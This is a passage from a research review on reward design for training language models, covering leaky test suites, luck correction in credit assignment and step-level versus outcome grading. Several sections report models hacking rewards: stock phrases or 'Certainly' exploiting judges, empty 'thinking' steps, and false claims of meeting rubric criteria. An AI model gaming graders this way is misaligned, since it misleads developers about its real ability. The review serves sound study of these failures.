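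The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training turned out. The researchers halved the tolerant checker's margin so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the one-sided margin taught the models to aim too high or too low.

### A comparison on real tests

Those errors were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used test suite, MBPP, and preregistered the main hypotheses and the analysis. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones.

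Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. One set of runs used the original tests for the reward, and the other used only the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 other problems using extra tests.

The models trained on the extra tests did better by 0.20 percentage points. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had registered as acceptable. But training added only 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP problems, and less on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a quarter of the gain from training.

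Measured reward differed much more. During training, it was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. A developer who judged progress by training reward would have seen an improvement that did not appear on new problems.

In Zhang's study, a program counts as a false positive if it passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests have faults too, such as rejecting valid code or using inputs that the problem rules out. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that 47.57 per cent were truly wrong. The plausible range is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent, because the false positives cluster in a few problems. Earlier versions of the rules gave 69 and then 60 per cent, before Zhang recognised more of the faults in the tests.

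The share of rewarded programs that were false positives hardly changed, rising from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. Truly wrong code therefore made up about 7 per cent of the programs rewarded under the original tests.

An audit that took little compute predicted where false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one such program, false positives later made up 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1 per cent on other problems.

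Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong share of false positives | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation between the early audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positives' share of rewarded programs during training | Flat | Falling | Flat |

Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly, so their higher figure may partly reflect faults in the tests.

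### Selection or exploitation?

Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models were already making, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. Zhang sampled new programs from the models as they were before training and checked them for 11 recurring errors. Among the programs that the weak tests accepted, 9 of the 11 errors were at least as common before training as after. Zhang also searched the false positives for signs of deliberate tricks and found none.

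When a group contains both a correct program and a false positive, they earn the same reward and the same advantage. Training reinforces both without favoring either, so we wouldn't expect the ratio between them to change, which fits the flat share.

In 11.9 per cent of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update encouraged only wrong code. This share did not grow either. One possible reason is that the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem. A mistake that passes one problem's tests usually earns no reward on the next, whereas writing "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

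Four hundred steps might be too few for exploitation to develop, so Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs were more likely than not to miss a rise of four percentage points.

These models all have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs for a single family of problems. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer tasks.

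### Where exploitation grew

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrongly given credit became steadily more common as larger models trained. The models answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, decided which criteria on a checklist each answer met. Its decisions were compared with those of a panel of stronger models. Early in training, about 39 per cent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met were not met, and this share had risen by about 25 percentage points by the end. The pattern was the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi note that the share did not rise in this way with a stronger judge in the same study.

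This suggests that the kind of checker matters at least as much as the size of the model. Plesner and colleagues' work on MBPP supports this, because its programs were as short as Zhang's. They replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The model's real score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 87.1 and stayed close to that. However, they ran each judge only once, and their 8-billion-parameter model was several times larger than Zhang's.

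A judge can have a weakness that a model can exploit on every question, as the trigger words showed. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 per cent of a model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted. Fixed rules can have general weaknesses too. On a set of logic puzzles, a checker tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. Measured and true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and Zhang's runs lasted well beyond that point.

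Longer programs leave more room for gaps in the checks. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended work, in coding agents on tasks of different sizes. The level of hacking that marks the start of the worst tenth of runs rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Individual runs vary widely around this trend, and more capable models did better. The agents had already finished training, so these results don't measure learning. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of the checkers used for such long tasks, but no study of training a model against them.

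## Can luck be removed without judging the reasoning?

Better tests can stop a checker from accepting wrong programs, but a good bet can still lose by chance. To correct for this, a training procedure can replace the actual result of a choice with its expected result. Nobody has to read the agent's reasoning, but the procedure needs a way to estimate the expected result. ESPER averages over similar trajectories, and market prices can provide the estimate for forecasts.

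Suppose an agent again picks equally often between the 60 per cent bet and the 40 per cent bet. Before it chooses, its chance of winning is 0.5. The choice moves that chance to 0.6 or 0.4, and the draw then moves it to 1 or 0:

| Choice and result | Change due to the choice | Change due to chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% bet, win | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 60% bet, loss | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
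| 40% bet, win | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 40% bet, loss | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Training on results uses the total reward, including the part due to luck. A perfect correction would use only the change in expected reward due to the choice, which is the same whether the bet wins or loses.

Longer tasks split in the same way. As before, $V$ and $Q$ stand for the expected final reward before and after the agent chooses an action. If the only reward comes at the end, then

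$$R - V(s_0) = \underbrace{\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big]}_{\text{choices}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \big[V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{chance}},$$

where the value of the final situation is the reward itself. The chance terms average zero. The difficulty is that $V$ and $Q$ are unknown.

### How much of a reward is luck?

The law of total variance measures the two parts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, apply it to language-model agents:

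$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{differences between choices}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{what happens afterwards}}.$$

For the two bets, the choice contributes 0.01 of the total variance of 0.25, and chance contributes the other 0.24, or 96 per cent. In a long task, the agent's own later choices also count as noise when evaluating an early step.

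Trading is harder still. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per cent per trade on average, and single trades vary around that with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The average of $n$ independent trades has a standard error of $10\%/\sqrt{n}$, so the edge stands two standard errors from zero when

$$1\% = 2 \times \frac{10\%}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = 400.$$

Even then, the measured average falls short of two standard errors half the time. It takes about 780 trades to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the edge.

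Independence matters as much as the number of trades. If every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.01, because the same market moves affect them all, then however many trades there are, the standard error never falls below 1 per cent, which is as large as the edge. A method that removed 90 per cent of the variance would reduce the number of independent trades needed from 400 to 40.

### Predicting the reward with a second network

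PPO's second network, the value network, predicts the final reward from each point in an attempt. It learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Subtracting its prediction from the final reward removes luck that came before a step, such as an easy question, but not luck that came after it. Comparing the prediction just after the step with the one just before it can remove later luck as well, but the credit given to the step is then only as accurate as those predictions.

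*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested such predictions on competition mathematics. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 256 times and took its success rate as the true value. The predictions of PPO's value network were inaccurate at first and gradually improved until 65 per cent fell within 0.05 of the true value. When the researchers used the network to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in rewards, which is a standard sign that a network is well trained. A network can do that by separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare steps.

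### Running the model again from the same point

VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the value network with fresh attempts. At the end of each reasoning step, the program samples nine continuations of the text from the model and records the share that succeed. The step's credit is the share after it minus the share before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, its credit is about 0.56.

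VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling on both sets of mathematics problems the researchers tried. Sampling the extra continuations made each update slower, but the model needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy:

| Model size | Slowdown per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | up to 5 times | 9 times | 3.0 times |
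| 7 billion parameters | up to 2 times | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The tuned version of PPO in this comparison subtracted the network's prediction from the final reward, so each step's credit still included luck from later steps. VinePPO's better results may come partly from removing that luck and partly from better estimates.

In mathematics, re-running removes the luck in the model's own later steps, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves 3 × 4 + 5 in 90 per cent of attempts, but in only 10 per cent once it has written that 3 × 4 is 13. If it then writes that 13 + 5 is 17, success is almost certain. Re-running credits each step with the change in the success rate, so the first error gets −0.8 and the second gets +0.9. The method favours steps that make the right answer more likely, whether or not they are sound. It also doesn't correct a faulty checker.

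The before-and-after comparison also works only if a step always leads to the same next situation, as it does when a model adds text to a page. It doesn't remove the luck from a bet. A win raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the credit is +0.5, the same as without re-running. To remove the luck, the procedure would have to go back to the moment before the bet, place the same bet many times and average the results, which is possible in a simulator but not in a live market.

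### Luck-adjusted scores in poker

Poker matches against people are hard to repeat, but the odds of the cards are known. The program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and introduces a score that adjusts each hand for luck.

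For every card dealt, the score adds a correction:

$$\mathbb{E}_c[u(c)] - u(c_{\text{dealt}}),$$

where $u(c)$ is an estimate of what the player's position is worth after card $c$. Suppose the next card helps a player one time in four, and the estimate is +10 chips if it does and −2 if it doesn't. The average is +1, so the score takes away 9 chips when the helpful card comes and adds 3 when it doesn't. Over many hands these corrections cancel out. They would cancel even if the estimates were wrong, because the same estimates enter both terms. Poor estimates make the score noisier without biasing it, provided that nobody adjusts them after seeing the hands.

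AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, and it averages over the private cards that player could have held. This suits scoring a whole strategy, but a training procedure would have to keep the effect of the player's choices in the score, because it compares those choices.

In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two programs, the standard deviation per hand fell from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone lowered it only to 21.3. The implementation that *PokerSkill* (2026) uses to score language models at poker cuts the variance about 30-fold, so 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000.

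Adjusting for luck with AIVAT can reverse the apparent result. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports a raw loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88, and a gain of 48 after the adjustment, with a standard error of 25.

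### Estimates that carry luck of their own

Kim and Sandholm also show that value estimates can give false results when they are tuned on the hands under evaluation. When they tuned the estimates to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, although one player's gain is another's loss and poker players regard a tenth of a big blind as immense. By tuning the estimates for a chosen conclusion, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

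Correcting for luck also failed when the value model had too little training data. Kim and Sandholm trained a model on 1,000 hands at a time and applied it to other hands. This raised the standard error from 88, with no correction, to 99. Giving less weight to hands where the model's estimates were uncertain lowered it to 75.

A value network can go wrong in the same way during training, because it learns from the outcomes it is supposed to correct. If a certain kind of trade happened to win the few times an agent tried it, the network will rate that position highly and credit the agent for getting into it again, treating luck as skill. With no other information, the network would need the same hundreds of independent trades to detect the trading strategy's 1 per cent edge. It is more useful when it can draw on data beyond the decision under review, such as known odds or thousands of similar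 cases.

### Credit for the steps of an agent

Language-model agents take many actions before they get a reward, and several recent methods try to divide the credit among those actions. GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds situations that recur across attempts at the same task and compares the rewards that followed each action there. Wang and colleagues found that luck still affects this comparison a good deal. In one shopping task, two attempts correctly selected the "three meat" flavour on the same page. One finished in 8 steps, while the other visited more pages and finished in 23. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, the same correct click received a credit of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

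Their method, AdaStep, multiplies the step-level credit by the share of variance that the choice explains:

$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)}.$$

For the two bets, $w$ would be 0.04. In the shopping task the click received +1.07 and +0.35, so AdaStep corrected the sign but did not make the two values equal. AdaStep adds the weighted credit to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt, and that advantage still contains all the luck in the result.

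The weight is estimated from only a few attempts. The smallest group for which AdaStep calculates a weight has two actions with two rewards each. Even if the choice of action makes no difference, the formula will on average attribute a third of the variance to it, because averages of so few rewards differ by chance. In still smaller groups, AdaStep gives the step-level credit full weight. This worked better in Wang and colleagues' tests than ignoring the credit, although it sounds backwards.

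*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies re-running to agents while limiting the computation it takes. Its method, PROVER, uses a language model to compare successful and failed attempts and pick up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The program restores the environment to its state before those turns and runs the agent eight times, then does the same from the state after them. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the turns earn the difference as extra credit, so the language model chooses which turns to test but not how much credit they get.

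Both methods beat GRPO and GiGPO on these tests, which cover household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and answering questions by searching (SearchQA):

| Method and model size | Test | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStep, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 80.5% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| AdaStep, 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| PROVER, 4 billion | ALFWorld | 93.8% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
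| PROVER, 4 billion | WebShop | 45.7% | 40.9% | 47.9% |
| PROVER, 4 billion | SearchQA | 40.9% | 41.8% | 47.0% |

Extra attempts alone don't explain PROVER's gains. When Jung and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO the same number of additional runs, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.8, compared with 60.1 for GRPO without the extra runs and 64.4 for PROVER. Choosing the turns at random also did worse than PROVER on all three tests.

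PROVER still rewards some luck because it uses only positive differences. If the turns left the chance of success unchanged at 25 per cent, there would still be a 39 per cent chance that the eight runs started after them had more successes than the eight started before them, and the useless turns would then earn credit. The method also assumes that the chosen turns always have the same effect. If a search engine happened to return a good page during those turns, every run from the later state would start with that page.

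### Do agent studies measure luck?

Most of this evidence consists of overall success rates, which can rise for reasons unrelated to luck. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *STEP*. They examined 100 failed attempts at computer tasks by hand and found that 78 contained sequences of steps identical to those in successful attempts, so training on results would have penalised good work. To avoid this, they train only on successes and give every step in a success the same credit. This prevents good steps in unlucky attempts from being penalised, but it still rewards bad steps in lucky ones.

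Wang and colleagues measured the noise in 3,666 groups of recorded WebShop attempts, where the attempts in each group had reached the same situation. They split the rewards for each action in half, calculated credit from one half, and checked it against the average of the other, held-out half. AdaStep's credit for the same action varied 64 per cent less than GiGPO's, and its squared error against the held-out averages was 34 per cent lower. The second figure matters more, because a method could remove all the variation by giving every step zero credit. The held-out averages come from small samples, so they only roughly approximate the true values.

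Such measurements require situations that recur exactly or that a program can restore. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that feeding an agent's text history back to the model doesn't restore the world outside it. Without the hidden state, it may be impossible to determine even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose the logs come from an operator who could see whether a server was running, used tool A when it was and tool B when it wasn't, and always succeeded. These logs fit two possible worlds equally well. In the first, A always works and B works only when the server is down. In the second, B always works and A works only when the server is up. Tool A is the better choice in the first world and tool B in the second, but no quantity of such logs can show which world is the real one.

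The survey recommends repeating supposedly identical re-runs to see how much their results differ. Of the 42 credit-assignment papers it examined in full, 19 proposed methods that explicitly deal with limits on replaying an attempt.

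## How much does grading each step help in mathematics and code?

Rerunning a model from the middle of a solution shows which steps made a right answer more likely, but it also credits an error that cancels an earlier one. To avoid this, a grader has to judge the step itself. Researchers have compared step grading with answer checking since 2022, mostly in mathematics. Step grading seems to increase the number of right answers only a little, and the number of sound solutions by more.

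### Right answers and sound solutions

Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error and reasoning error for a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with at least one faulty step among those that reach the right answer. People estimated it by reading 200 solutions from each version of the model. Each version generated 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

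| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
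| The same, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, training on final answers and training on human solutions produced almost the same final-answer error, although the human solutions contained hundreds of tokens per question and a final answer contains one to four. The model trained on final answers gave faulty reasons for its right answers more often. One of its solutions correctly doubled a day's six face masks to cover two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain because raters disagreed. Reasoning error was 7.9 per cent for the model trained on final answers and 4.8 per cent for the one trained on human solutions if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7 and 18.0 per cent if one rater was enough.

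Sounder reasoning also made wrong answers easier to catch. When a reward model could decline to answer 30 per cent of the questions, final-answer error fell to about a fifth of its previous level for the model trained on human solutions and a third for the one trained on final answers.

The process reward model hardly improved on the outcome reward model, which was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with labels based on final answers only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, so a model trained to predict success learns to check the steps. They expect this to work less well outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help to produce a good result. The process model was also trained on human labels for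 only 1,560 solutions.

### Choosing among many solutions

Step grading clearly beat outcome grading when it had far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict whether each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step grader's top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an outcome grader and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote.

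The two graders had learned from different data. The step grader saw mostly convincing wrong solutions, chosen to expose its mistakes, while the outcome grader saw a random sample about ten times as large. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues let the large step grader stand in for the human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for every step up to the first mistake;
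- one label for the whole solution, based on the large grader's view of its steps;
- one label for the whole solution, based on its final answer.

The step labels worked best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labelling a whole solution by whether its steps were correct also worked noticeably better than labelling it by its answer, because it didn't reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning. So part of the benefit of step labels comes from not rewarding lucky guesses, and the rest comes from showing where a solution went wrong.

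In the same experiment, a few step labels and many outcome labels produced similar graders, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that step labels improved results as much as using about eight times the training compute would have. But Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

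Since then, many researchers have looked for cheaper step labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM derived them from final answers. *LeanPRM* trains its own grader on labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Others have trained models without step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of learning directly from outcomes.

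### Two ways to label a step

A person, a language model or a proof checker can judge whether a step is valid given the steps before it. The alternative is to sample new continuations from that step and count how many reach the right answer, as VinePPO does. This requires an answer key but no judge.

It also lets luck back in. Take the model that still reaches 17 in 10 per cent of attempts after writing that 3 × 4 is 13. If a step counts as good when any of eight continuations succeeds, the chance that this wrong step passes is

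$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

Sampling more continuations under the same rule makes matters worse. With 32 of them, the wrong step passes 97 per cent of the time. A stricter rule fixes this but creates another problem:

| Share of continuations that succeed | Passes if at least one of eight succeeds | Passes if at least four of eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% |
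| 30% | 94% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 64% |

A sound step in a hard problem may lead to the right answer only 30 per cent of the time, because the model often fails later. The stricter rule would reject such a step four times in five. If a sound step in a hard problem and a wrong step in an easy one both lead to the right answer 10 per cent of the time, no threshold can separate them.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states the assumption under which the method would work: the answer is right if and only if every step is correct. Under this assumption, a step is correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it. The cancelling errors in 3 × 4 + 5 violate the assumption because incorrect steps lead to the right answer.

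Continuations also take a lot of compute. Labelling a 16-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 128 runs. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that OmegaPRM reduces the work by searching only for the first error. It tests a step in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the first error, and repeats. For 16 steps, that takes four tests, or 32 runs. But if even one continuation from a step after the error happens to reach the right answer, the search moves to the wrong half.

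### What the Qwen team found

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared 7-billion-parameter graders trained on step labels from continuations, a larger language model or people. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues' published data. The team measured how well each grader finds errors with an F1 score, which combines its accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must locate the first error, with its accuracy on error-free ones. They also had each grader choose the best of eight solutions.

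| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Error finding, four tests | Error finding, hardest test | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels produced the model that was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Continuation labels did best on grade-school problems but failed on harder ones, where the model writing the continuations is less reliable.

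The last column reverses the ranking. Choosing from eight solutions counts only final answers, so a grader is not penalised for accepting a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, and a strict grader may score lower for rejecting one. None of the three graders beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2 per cent. A developer who tuned graders on this test alone could end up with one that mostly checks answers. Zhang and colleagues found that four published process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions.

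They also tested graders on 259 solutions to very hard problems, each with a right answer but a wrong step. A grader trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels found the wrong step in 1.2 per cent of them, and one trained on human labels found it in 28.2 per cent.

Raising the threshold for a good step from one successful continuation in eight to seven in eight made the graders steadily worse, as expected if many sound steps have low success rates. The team got better results by keeping a solution only if the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 per cent of the data. Their final 7-billion-parameter grader, trained this way on a larger collection, scored 73.5 on error finding and identified the faulty step in 56.0 per cent of the 259 lucky solutions.

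Even so, being better at finding errors hardly helped the grader pick right answers. The team's 72-billion-parameter step grader scored 78.3 on error finding, while an outcome grader of the same size scored 38.9. When choosing from eight solutions, the step grader picked a right answer 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for the outcome grader.

### Can totals reveal the value of each step?

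Jia and colleagues question whether step labels add much to what a learner could work out from outcomes. Suppose a shopper has many receipts that list the items bought and the total, but not the individual prices. If the same items recur in different combinations, the shopper can calculate each item's price. Similarly, a program can estimate step rewards that add up to the total reward of each recorded attempt, then train a policy on them.

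The number of recordings this takes depends on how well they cover the new policy's behaviour. Imagine a task with 20 steps and two options at each, where the situation is just the step number. If the recorded policy chose at random, a new policy that always picks the first option takes each of its actions twice as often as the old one did. But its complete sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million recordings. Conventional wisdom held that learning from outcomes requires coverage of complete sequences. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of the individual steps is enough:

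$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its average under the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions the program considers. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor. $C$ is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of taking an action in a given situation and the old policy's. In the example, $C$ is 2 rather than a million.

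Learning from outcome feedback may therefore take more attempts than learning from step feedback, but only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps, $H$. That factor can matter, because the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3$ in this bound, and $H^3$ is 1,000 for a ten-step task. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on $H$ can be reduced.

The theorem also fits language models less well than it fits robots or games. When a model writes text, its situation is everything it has written so far, so the same situation rarely recurs in a different solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences.

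The theorem doesn't cover lucky guesses either, because it defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure validity, the steps with cancelling errors in 3 × 4 + 5 receive no reward in total, but an ordinary answer checker gives them full reward. If the only true reward is for the final answer, the total matches the checker's reward, but the step rewards don't measure whether the steps are valid. The theorem shows that outcomes can be used to identify which steps contributed to the reward, even if those steps are invalid.

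It applies only to recorded data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a learner that collects its own attempts, and it learns efficiently from outcomes in many settings. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed to learn this problem grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with outcomes alone.

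Jia and colleagues also examine using continuation success rates as step rewards. Suppose the old policy picks first steps A and B equally often. It succeeds 70 per cent of the time after A, whatever it does next, but only 20 per cent of the time after B, because it usually misses a second step that always works. Its overall success rate is 45 per cent.

| First step | Success rate after it | Success rate after the best second step | Sum of the rates | Sum of the changes |
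|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.4 | +0.25 |
| B | 20% | 100% | 1.2 | +0.55 |

Adding up the success rates favours A, but adding up the changes favours B, and a policy that starts with B can succeed every time. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, which is the advantage, always preserves the best policy, while rewarding the success rate can lead to a policy whose reward is at least a third below the maximum. Like VinePPO's credit, rewarding the change doesn't remove lucky guesses.

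### Step rewards during training

Recent methods combine step scores with an answer check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checks intermediate work with fixed rules. For mathematics, a program tests whether the equations a model writes are true. For code, it reruns the developer's tests on the version of the code that the model had tested. Training uses outcomes alone for the first 50 updates, then a randomly weighted mixture of outcomes and checks. When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, outcome-only GRPO provides no learning signal, but the step checks can still give the attempts different scores.

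On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several pieces of evidence, the rules check whether the model's quotations appear in the source. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.18 per cent with these checks and 57.73 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The mathematics rules would catch 3 × 4 = 13 but would pass a true equation that has nothing to do with the problem.

In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) have the model write its reasoning as a network of linked steps. They reward features such as an unbroken path from the given facts to the answer, though such a path can still contain a false step. To keep these rewards from outweighing correctness, they use them only to increase the advantage of a right answer or reduce that of a wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on such networks improved from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 53.9 to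 56.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These comparisons don't include the same model trained on outcomes alone, so they don't show how much the network rewards contributed.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores only to decide which attempts to train on, keeping those whose scores agree with their results. Averaging each attempt's step scores worked better than taking the lowest or adding them up. Taking the lowest made the choice depend on a single badly graded step, and adding them up favoured long solutions.

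### Steps that merely please the grader

When step scores are the actual reward, adding them up can do more damage. Ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each earn 5 points, while a good three-step solution scoring 0.9 per step earns 2.7. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed scores learned to write only "thinking" steps, which the grader scored highly, without solving the problem. Using the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum made training more stable, since extra steps can't raise a minimum.

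Scoring a solution by its lowest step doesn't protect against every weakness in the grader. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and the researchers attribute about 43 per cent of the increase in reward to style. One of their graders was the 7-billion-parameter model that the Qwen team had built with agreed labels, and the reward was the lowest step score it gave. With this grader, the trained model learned to avoid errors by writing very little and leaving out the substance. With Skywork's grader, it learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

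Tiwari and colleagues had also paired solutions with unrelated questions, and the Qwen grader's scores mostly stayed high. The grader is meant to find the first wrong step, and a step can be true without helping to answer the question. The training experiment is a severe test, because a small model faced competition problems and no answer check penalised its empty solutions. Still, it shows that a grader can be good at finding errors in ordinary solutions and be unsafe to train against.

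Similar failures occur outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched people's. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give it high scores. The study regraded such responses by requiring the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in graders, and the reward often kept rising after real quality had levelled off or fallen. This did not happen in two settings, which the study attributes to the model rarely producing the behaviour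 the biased grader favoured.

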